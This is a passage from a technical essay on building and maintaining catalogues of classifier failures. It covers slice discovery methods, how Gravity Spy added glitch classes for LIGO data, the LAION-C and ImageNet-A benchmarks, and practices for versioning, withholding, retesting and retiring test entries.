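The estimators therefore need a separate random sample of failures, sorted by people who have agreed on the categories. If 170 of the 200 failures belong to modes already in the catalogue, the catalogue covers about 85% of the van's failures, give or take 5 percentage points. This percentage is often more useful than the number of modes, because a catalogue with only half the modes could still cover nearly all the failures.

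### Testing whether a list of factors is complete

Idrissi and colleagues checked whether the sixteen factors in ImageNet-X had left anything out. Annotators marked the factors and also described in one word how each photograph differed from typical ones of its class. The researchers then examined what they call the 20 most common answers, although the paper prints only 19. These include "close-up", "top-view", "grass", "black" and "facing-left". All of them fit one of the sixteen factors, and they conclude that the one-word answers confirm the list.

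This is weak evidence, mainly because of the order of the questions. The form showed annotators all sixteen factors and asked them to tick the ones that applied before asking for a description in their own words. Annotators who had just chosen between pose, colour and background would probably keep describing pictures in those terms. Several of the common answers, such as "pattern", "color" and "background", repeat the form's wording.

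Looking only at the most common answers makes a gap even harder to find. If a missing factor affected 100 of the 50,000 photographs and annotators described it in several different ways, none of their words would come near the top 20. Yet the list includes rarer factors, such as unusual brightness, which annotators marked in only 95 images. The factors are also so broad that most answers fit one of them. "Top-view" counts as pose, for example, although a photograph taken from directly above may cause different errors from one of an animal lying down.

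In a better test, people who have never seen the list would describe what is unusual about each input in a random sample of the classifier's failures. Other people would then sort the descriptions into the existing factors or "other". The "other" option matters because raters in the CATS4ML contest often chose it to explain a model's error. Gravity Spy similarly looks for new kinds of glitch among those that fit none of its classes. The curator could sort the "other" descriptions into new factors and, because the failures would be a random sample, apply the Good-Turing estimator to the result.

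### Software that looks for groups of errors

Software can also search for groups that nobody has named. Researchers call this slice discovery. An error slice is a set of inputs that share a describable property and on which the classifier does unusually badly. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which deals with medical images, defines the property by comparing error rates within a class:

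e(class y, with the property) ≫ e(class y, without it)

where e is the error rate. If the van's classifier gets 30% of town streets with wet roads wrong but only 2% of those with dry roads, a wet road is such a property. An input can belong to several slices at once, such as wet roads and dusk.

Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) is an early and well-known example. It uses a model such as CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers. It then groups images that are alike both in content and in how the classifier gets them wrong. Because CLIP can turn text into the same kind of numbers, Domino can search a large collection of phrases for the ones closest to each cluster. For the van, it might describe one cluster as "a photo of a wet street".

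According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), the groups these methods find are often incoherent and hard to interpret, because the numbers mix many properties of an image. Many newer methods reverse the order, so that people or a vision-language model first give each image tags, such as "wet road" or "lorry", and the software then looks for combinations of tags with a high error rate. Every group then has a clear description. But the software can't find a group that the tags don't describe, so incomplete tags cause the same problem as an incomplete list of factors. *GH-ESD* (2025), which describes a method for tasks such as finding individual objects in a picture, likewise warns that automatically generated guesses about failures may be incomplete.

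Both papers point to a more basic limit: software can only group failures that the test data contains. If the van's test set has no black frames, no method of sorting it will reveal that the classifier labels them as tunnels. *FailureAtlas* tries to get around this by generating new tests, though for text-to-image models and not for classifiers. Its search selects which prompts to try next, but there are far more possible prompts than anyone could test, and generating each image takes time.

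The number of clusters found also can't replace the Chao1 estimate, because in many methods the user sets that number. A user who asks for 25 clusters will get 25, regardless of how many failure modes there are.

A group is useful only if somebody can work out what it means. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested this by showing people groups found by slice discovery methods and asking them where the model was failing. It found that people don't necessarily draw the right conclusion when the images in a group clearly have something in common, though researchers had often assumed they would. A description can fit most of the images in a group even though the model does not do badly on all images that fit it.

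In an invented example, software finds a group of 20 frames, of which the van's classifier gets 15 wrong. Eighteen of the 20 show a wet road, so a developer concludes that the classifier fails on wet roads. But the classifier gets only 18 of the test set's 2,000 wet-road frames wrong, an error rate of 0.9%, which is close to its usual 0.8%. The real cause might be reflections of street lights in puddles, which appear in most of the group but in few of the other wet-road frames.

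The study also found that different people form different hypotheses about the same group. One developer might blame the wet road, another the dusk and a third the reflections. The paper suggests using such disagreement to consider a wider range of possible errors. The van's developers could have three people write down their explanations separately, collect new frames that fit each one, and run the classifier on all of them. If the error rate is high only for frames with reflections, the developers add "reflected lights" to the catalogue as a category, with those frames as its first entries.

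## Revising the catalogue as inputs and classifiers change

The van's developers will have to keep adding categories such as "reflected lights", because cameras, roads and weather change. They will also have to reconsider old entries, because a new classifier may get nearly all of them right. Gravity Spy, a project that has sorted noise in gravitational-wave detectors since 2016, shows how categories can be updated for new inputs. Old entries can become easy for new classifiers, as has happened with image benchmarks that were hard in 2019.

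### How Gravity Spy chose its first classes

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors, in Livingston, Louisiana, and Hanford, Washington. They register tiny changes in the length of their 4-kilometre arms when a gravitational wave passes, such as one from merging black holes. They also pick up glitches, short bursts of noise from sources such as ground motion or laser fluctuations. A glitch can hide a real signal or look like one. *Gravity Spy* (Zevin, Coughlin and colleagues, 2016) reports that the first observing run produced about a million glitches in 51.5 days.

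Gravity Spy turns each glitch into a spectrogram, a picture that shows time along the bottom, frequency up the side and energy as colour. A glitch's shape in the picture often hints at its cause. A neural network sorts the pictures into classes, and volunteers on the website Zooniverse sort some of them too.

Nobody had a complete list of classes at the start. Experts began with a few documented types, looked through large numbers of spectrograms, and added a class when they noticed a new shape. This gave them only about 100 examples per class. They trained a rough classifier on these examples. It was right 80% to 90% of the time, and they used it to group the remaining glitches so that people could check them faster. Volunteers found two more classes, Helix and Paired Doves, while testing the website.

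The finished training set had 7,718 images in 20 classes. The largest class was Blip, a short, teardrop-shaped burst, with 1,869 images. Paired Doves had only 30, but LIGO needed to recognise these glitches because they resemble the signal from two merging objects. One class, "None of the Above", was for anything that didn't fit the others.

### Machine scores and volunteers' labels

New volunteers see glitches that the classifier has confidently assigned to one of two distinctive classes, and they choose between those classes and "None of the Above". As they improve, they move up through levels with more classes and images classified with less confidence. The most advanced volunteers get the glitches that nobody else could place. *Gravity Spy: Lessons Learned and a Path Forward* (Zevin, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which volunteers who worked through the levels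 were more accurate and classified more glitches than beginners who were shown every class at once.

The team had planned to promote volunteers who agreed with the classifier's confident answers, so that nobody would spend time on images with known labels. But the classifier was sometimes confidently wrong, and a volunteer who corrected it would have lost credit. Promotion therefore depends on expert-labelled images. In the 2016 design, these make up 40% of the images a beginner sees, and the share falls as the volunteer labels them correctly.

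An image leaves circulation and joins the training set once its label is certain enough. To decide this, the 2016 design combines the volunteers' answers into a probability for each class, taking into account which classes each volunteer tends to confuse. It then averages this probability with the classifier's:

score for a class = (volunteers' probability + classifier's probability) / 2

Suppose the volunteers' answers give Blip a probability of 0.98 and the classifier gives it 0.70. The score is 0.84, which is enough if the threshold for Blips is 0.80. If the classifier is instead 99% sure that the glitch is a Whistle, Blip can score at most 0.505 even when every volunteer chooses it. The image then goes to more advanced volunteers, so they review glitches that the classifier confidently mislabels.

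Retraining was slower than expected. The team planned to retrain the classifier after every 100 newly labelled images, but had not fully automated this by 2023. The volunteers' labels contained errors, and rare classes had few examples. Meanwhile, LIGO scientists who needed quick labels used the classifier's output without waiting for the volunteers. The project therefore shifted the volunteers' effort towards improving the training set and finding new classes. A few people do most of this work, since half of the volunteers classify no more than two glitches.

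### From "None of the Above" to the Crown class

LIGO's third observing run lasted from April 2019 to March 2020, and the classifier by then had 22 classes. Soni, Berry and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering features in gravitational-wave data*, describe two signs that it needed another class. Of the Livingston glitches that it labelled with more than 90% confidence, 12% went to "None of the Above". It also assigned some glitches with arches about 0.3 seconds long to Scattered Light, a class for stray laser light that bounces back into the main beam. Scattered Light arches normally last several seconds.

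Volunteers had noticed the short arches before the run began. They tagged unusual images in the project's forum, gathered similar ones into collections, and used a search tool that finds images the network represents similarly. They sometimes disagreed about whether to call an image a "crown", a "sparrow" or a "serpent".

On 14 March 2019, a volunteer used the project's template to propose a class called "sparrows". The proposal included a typical image, a short description of bursts between 25 and 40 Hz, measurements of their length and spacing, and a link to a collection of examples. Such collections usually contain about 75 images.

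Experienced volunteers or project scientists first check that a proposal is complete and new. LIGO experts then look for a cause of the glitch and decide whether the class is worth adding. They may reject the proposal if the glitch belongs to an existing class or occurred only briefly. The earlier Falcon proposal described a glitch that appeared only during a two-hour fault in June 2017.

"Sparrows" passed and became the Crown class. LIGO's own staff had independently noticed the same glitch, which they called Fast Scattering, and linked it to ground motion from sources such as trains. After the run, the team trained one classifier on 400 examples that the experts chose and another on 265 that the volunteers chose.

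The experts' classifier recognised more than 99% of the glitches that the volunteers' classifier called Crown. The volunteers' classifier recognised only about 85% of the glitches that the experts' classifier called Crown, and assigned 14% to Slow Scattering, the new name for Scattered Light. It did worst on loud glitches. Most of the volunteers' examples (221 of 265) came from a test period just before the run, and they were quieter than the experts' examples. Similarly, a classifier that learns a new "fog" category from frames of one misty morning could do poorly on thick fog.

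The table shows how the classifier's training set grew.

| Data included | Classes | Training examples | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 20 | 7,718 | Original set |
| First two runs | 22 | 7,932 | Added two classes that volunteers had found |
| First three runs | 23 | 9,631 | Added Fast Scattering and Low-frequency Blip; removed "None of the Above" |

Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal that classes were missing. The first classifier scored 97.1% on test images, but those images came from the same labelled collection as the training examples, so they contained nothing new. The share of inputs in "None of the Above" was more useful for detecting missing classes. The van's developers could track the share of frames that annotators file under "other".

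### How an update changes old labels

Soni and colleagues applied the retrained classifier to the recordings from the third run. The table shows the largest classes at Livingston, counting only labels with more than 90% confidence.

| Class | Old classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered Light, later Slow Scattering | 40.3% | 23.2% |
| Fast Scattering | – | 27.1% |
| Tomte | 13.9% | 19.3% |
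| None of the Above | 12.2% | – |
| Low-frequency Blip | – | 7.7% |

In an initial check on a fifth of the data, the update changed 42% of the labels at Livingston and 11% at Hanford. It affected old classes as well as new ones. The count for Tomte, another short glitch and a class since 2016, rose from about 27,000 to 39,000. The team had added 300 Tomte examples to stop the classifier confusing Tomtes with Low-frequency Blips, and the classifier could no longer put doubtful cases in "None of the Above". Comparing old labels for one year with new labels for the next could have shown a surge in Tomtes that never happened. A curator has to run the same classifier on all the inputs to follow a category over time.

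The team also tested the new classifier on 80 former Blips with low peak frequencies, and it classified 79 as Low-frequency Blips. This is only a modest check, because the team had used the same frequency range to choose the training examples.

Removing "None of the Above" forced the classifier to give every glitch a known label. Early in the fourth run, which began in 2023, volunteers noticed that the classifier was confidently labelling a new kind of glitch as Whistle. Whistle is one of the two classes that beginners learn first, so the error also affected their training images. The old classifier also assigned many new glitches to known classes, so it might have made the same mistake, but it could also label a glitch "None of the Above".

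### Gravity Spy in 2025 and 2026

Mackenzie, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Hunting for new glitches in LIGO data using community science*, report decisions on two more proposals. One is Vibration, an irregular noise lasting 1 to 4 seconds, which a volunteer had proposed in May 2019, more than six years earlier. The project will add the class because about 90% of the Livingston examples that volunteers had collected coincided with thunderstorms, which will keep happening.

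The other proposal, Photon Calibrator Meadow, described flame-like bursts that appeared for less than an hour in August 2024, when a calibration device malfunctioned. The bursts stopped once LIGO fixed the device. The project decided not to add the class, because an extra option with hardly any examples would confuse volunteers and the classifier. It will watch for the glitch to return.

These decisions suggest adding a category only when its inputs are likely to recur and somebody has a reason to treat them differently from those in existing categories. An input that doesn't justify a new category can still go in the catalogue. The van's developers could keep a single odd frame under "other" until they find more like it.

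Volunteers and the classifier can have different numbers of classes. When the fourth run began, volunteers could choose from 27 classes, while the classifier still had 23. *Poissonian Analysis of Glitches Observed in the LIGO Gravitational Wave Interferometers* (2025) also gives 23, though it analyses data from the third run.

*GSpyNetTree-O4* (2026) describes a related tool for checking possible gravitational-wave signals. Its developers added two scattering classes because these were the most common glitches in the third run, and another class that was common in a later test run. *Automatic classification pipeline for glitches in the Virgo detector* (2026) warns that Gravity Spy's classifier is overconfident and that some glitches from Virgo, a detector in Italy, may be out-of-distribution for a classifier designed for LIGO.

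The mix of glitches can also change within a single run. In *Analysis of LIGO glitches*, Ferreira, González and Salas (2025) randomly sampled 1,500 Livingston glitches from each month between May 2023 and January 2024 and used software to group them without predefined classes. One group, mostly arches at about 12 Hz, made up more than half of the glitches in August and nearly 80% in November. A different group was the largest from May to July, so a sample from those months would have represented the winter poorly.

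They also found that Livingston had about 31 glitches per hour, compared with 26 in the third run. Part of the increase may come from improvements to the detector, which can now pick up low-frequency noise it used to miss. The van's developers might similarly find new kinds of input after fitting a better camera, even if the roads stay the same.

### Why old corruptions may no longer be unfamiliar

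Changing the classifier can make an entry less informative, even if the input remains just as common. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that this has happened to ImageNet-C, the set of artificially damaged photographs. Networks trained only on ImageNet had seen little of this damage before the test, but many newer models learn from LAION and similar web image collections, which include many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed images. If such a model does well on ImageNet-C, it may be good at handling unfamiliar damage, or it may just have seen similar damage in training.

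They therefore designed six distortions that are unlikely to be common even on the web, each with five levels of severity. They grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 superclasses, such as dog, boat and fruit, because people can't easily choose from hundreds of options. Applying every distortion at every level to 273 photographs per superclass gives 131,040 distorted images. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five levels, for people and for EVA-G, the model with the highest overall score.

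| Distortion | Effect | Average person | Best person | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a picture of a similar colour | 51% | 58% | 49% |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its colours | 71% | 79% | 71% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short, bent strokes | 44% | 55% | 54% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with overlapping shapes | 34% | 40% | 81% |
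| Stickers | Covers the image with small pieces of other photographs | 29% | 36% | 53% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares | 53% | 63% | 97% |

EVA-G averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, compared with 47% for the average person and 20% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 54% on a sample of the images.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform people on unfamiliar distortions. The last three rows strongly support this, but the first three show no clear advantage for either models or people. Only 19 people took part, and each saw two of the distortions, with about 300 images of each. A person's score therefore has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points, and the "best person" is a different individual in different rows. Participants also had only 2.5 seconds to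 look at each image and 2 seconds to answer.

The models may also be using information that a catalogue's rule would exclude. At the highest severity, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models get the answer from the background. This test counts the label "boat" as correct even if the model based it on the surrounding water. Under the van's rule, a model should decline to label a scene that annotators can't recognise.

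LAION-C's distortions seem newer relative to LAION than ImageNet-C's. Searches of LAION easily turned up pictures resembling ImageNet-C's, and a standard measure of the distance between image collections put LAION-C further from LAION than ImageNet-C is, at about 70 against 40. Li and colleagues also point out that models score lower on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence, since a distortion can be difficult just because it hides the object.

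Li and colleagues helped separate the two explanations by training a large ViT on other photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 45% to 81% on mosaics. The distorted images therefore still contained enough information to identify most of the objects, and the model had failed largely because the distortions were unfamiliar. The experiment also shows how easily training can invalidate the test, and Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

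Models that score higher on ImageNet-C still usually score higher on LAION-C. Across 40 models, the two benchmarks' rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.66. Tau is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders, so the rankings agreed on about 83% of pairs. However, a high score on ImageNet-C is no longer good evidence that a model can handle damage it has never seen.

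The van's classifier should still be tested in fog even after it has been trained on thousands of foggy photographs, because the van will drive in fog. Mosaics would test how the classifier responds to unfamiliar inputs, but no van camera produces them.

### What a high score on ImageNet-A now shows

Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that two ResNet-50 networks misclassified, rose sharply in about three years. The first networks tested labelled between 2% and 28% of the photographs correctly. In 2021, Radford, Kim and colleagues reported 77.1% for CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. The following year, Yu, Wang and colleagues reported 90.2% for the CoCa model, which is about the same as estimated human accuracy.

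Classifiers have little room to improve beyond that. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 of the 7,500 labels are wrong, so a perfect classifier would score at most about 94%, unless it happened to repeat some of the labelling mistakes. A 1-percentage-point difference between two leading models is only 75 images, so label errors could easily account for it.

A high score on ImageNet-A shows that a model can handle most of the difficulties that caused two older networks to fail, but not that it rarely fails on unusual photographs in general. The pictures came from public websites, so a model trained on web data may have seen some of them. Scores also depend heavily on which networks' mistakes a test contains. A fine-tuned version of CoCa scored only 62% on ImageNet-M, which was drawn from the mistakes of stronger networks. A low score on ImageNet-A is still informative because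 it means that a new model fails on images that many others classify correctly.

### Versions, and a frozen set for comparison

People need to be able to add and correct catalogue entries without making old results meaningless. Each entry should have a permanent number and a version. If annotators change the expected response for entry 214 from "tunnel" to "decline", the entry becomes version 2, and version 1 stays on record. The whole catalogue also needs a release number, and testers should record the release and the exact classifier with every result.

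To identify the exact classifier, a record should give its design, its training data and the particular trained copy. Zevin, Jackson and colleagues found it difficult to keep track of Gravity Spy's classifiers because different people were changing the design and retraining existing designs on new data.

The curator should keep a frozen set for comparing classifiers and a growing set for new discoveries. Suppose the van's frozen set has 300 entries. The old classifier gets 90 of them wrong (30%) and a new one gets 60 wrong (20%). The developers then search for the new classifier's failures and find 100 more. If they add these to the frozen set, the new classifier gets 160 of 400 entries wrong (40%) and seems worse than the old one. If they add them to the growing set instead, the frozen set still shows the improvement from 30% to 20%.

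A frozen set may still contain wrong labels. The curator should correct these in a new release and rescore every classifier, which takes little work if the catalogue stores each classifier's output. After a few years the set may also be too easy or miss important new inputs. The developers can then draw a new frozen set from the growing one and run several classifiers on both the old and new frozen sets to show how the scores compare. As with any filtered set, they should avoid filling the new one with a single classifier's mistakes.

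### Withholding some entries

Once entries are public, other developers may train on them, deliberately or because a web scraper has collected them. The curator can guard against this by withholding some entries, as WildDash does with part of its driving scenes. The curator should choose these at random within each category, so that the published and withheld entries are equally difficult on average.

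Suppose there are 400 published entries and 400 withheld ones, and a classifier gets 88% of the published entries right but only 78% of the withheld ones. The margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The classifier has probably benefited from the published entries, and 78% is the better estimate of how it would do on similar inputs.

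A withheld set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a team tests 20 equally good versions of a classifier on the 400 entries and reports only the best, that version could score up to about 4 points too high by luck. The curator can limit how often each team submits a classifier and return only the overall score and the category results.

When the curator withholds entries, outsiders can't check their labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in supposedly unknown images only because they could look at the pictures. An independent reviewer should therefore have access to the withheld entries, and the curator can publish them when a new set replaces them.

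### Retesting old failures after an update

After every update, the developers should rerun the catalogue, including failures fixed in an earlier version, because retraining can bring them back. They should also rerun it after changing the confidence threshold, since this can turn a correct refusal into an accepted wrong answer.

Any test set filtered with the old classifier, including one made up only of its failures, makes the new classifier look better than it is. Suppose the old classifier made 80 errors on 10,000 random frames from the log. The new one corrects 40 of these, which looks like a large improvement. But it also gets 40 of the other 9,920 frames wrong (0.4%), so its overall error rate is still 0.8%. The developers would find these new errors only by retesting frames that the old classifier had got right.

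The developers then need to sort the new errors like any others. A fresh random sample from the log will supply some of these errors and let the developers repeat the Good-Turing estimate of how many failures belong to modes they haven't seen.

### When to retire an entry

Entries that every classifier gets right take time to maintain and say little about which classifier is better. But they may be the only warning if an old failure comes back. A reasonable rule is to retire a valid entry from the active set only when all of these are true:

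1. Every classifier still in use has given the expected response in three successive releases of the catalogue.
2. Other active entries cover the same failure mode.
3. A mistake on this input would do little harm.

The first condition alone is not enough. If each new version of a classifier has an 80% chance of getting an entry right, three versions in a row will get it right about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). The second condition makes it likely that a returning failure will show up elsewhere, if enough entries remain. Even if a classifier makes no mistakes on 50 entries, its error rate on such inputs could still be as high as 7%.

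Under the third condition, the black frame stays in the catalogue no matter how many classifiers decline it, because shutters will keep sticking and the wrong answer operates the headlights. If the firm removes this cause by replacing every camera with one that has no mechanical shutter, the developers can retire most of the black frames, much as Gravity Spy declined to add a class for a fault that LIGO had fixed. They would still want to keep a few, because a loose cable might also produce a black image.

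Duplicates and damaged files can be removed immediately. An entry with a wrong label should stay in the catalogue with its label corrected. If every classifier gets an entry wrong, its label may be wrong, so a person should check it before anyone concludes that the entry is too difficult to be useful.

Retiring entries that a classifier gets right raises its measured error rate. If a classifier gets 100 of 400 entries wrong and the curator retires 80 that it gets right, its error rate rises from 25% to 31% although the classifier has not changed. Curators should therefore retire entries only when a new frozen set replaces the old one.

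Developers should keep retired entries in an archive, with the date and reason each was retired. They don't need to test the classifier on the archive after every small update, but they should test it on every archived entry when they change the classifier's design or its main source of training data. Any entry that the new classifier gets wrong goes back into the active set.
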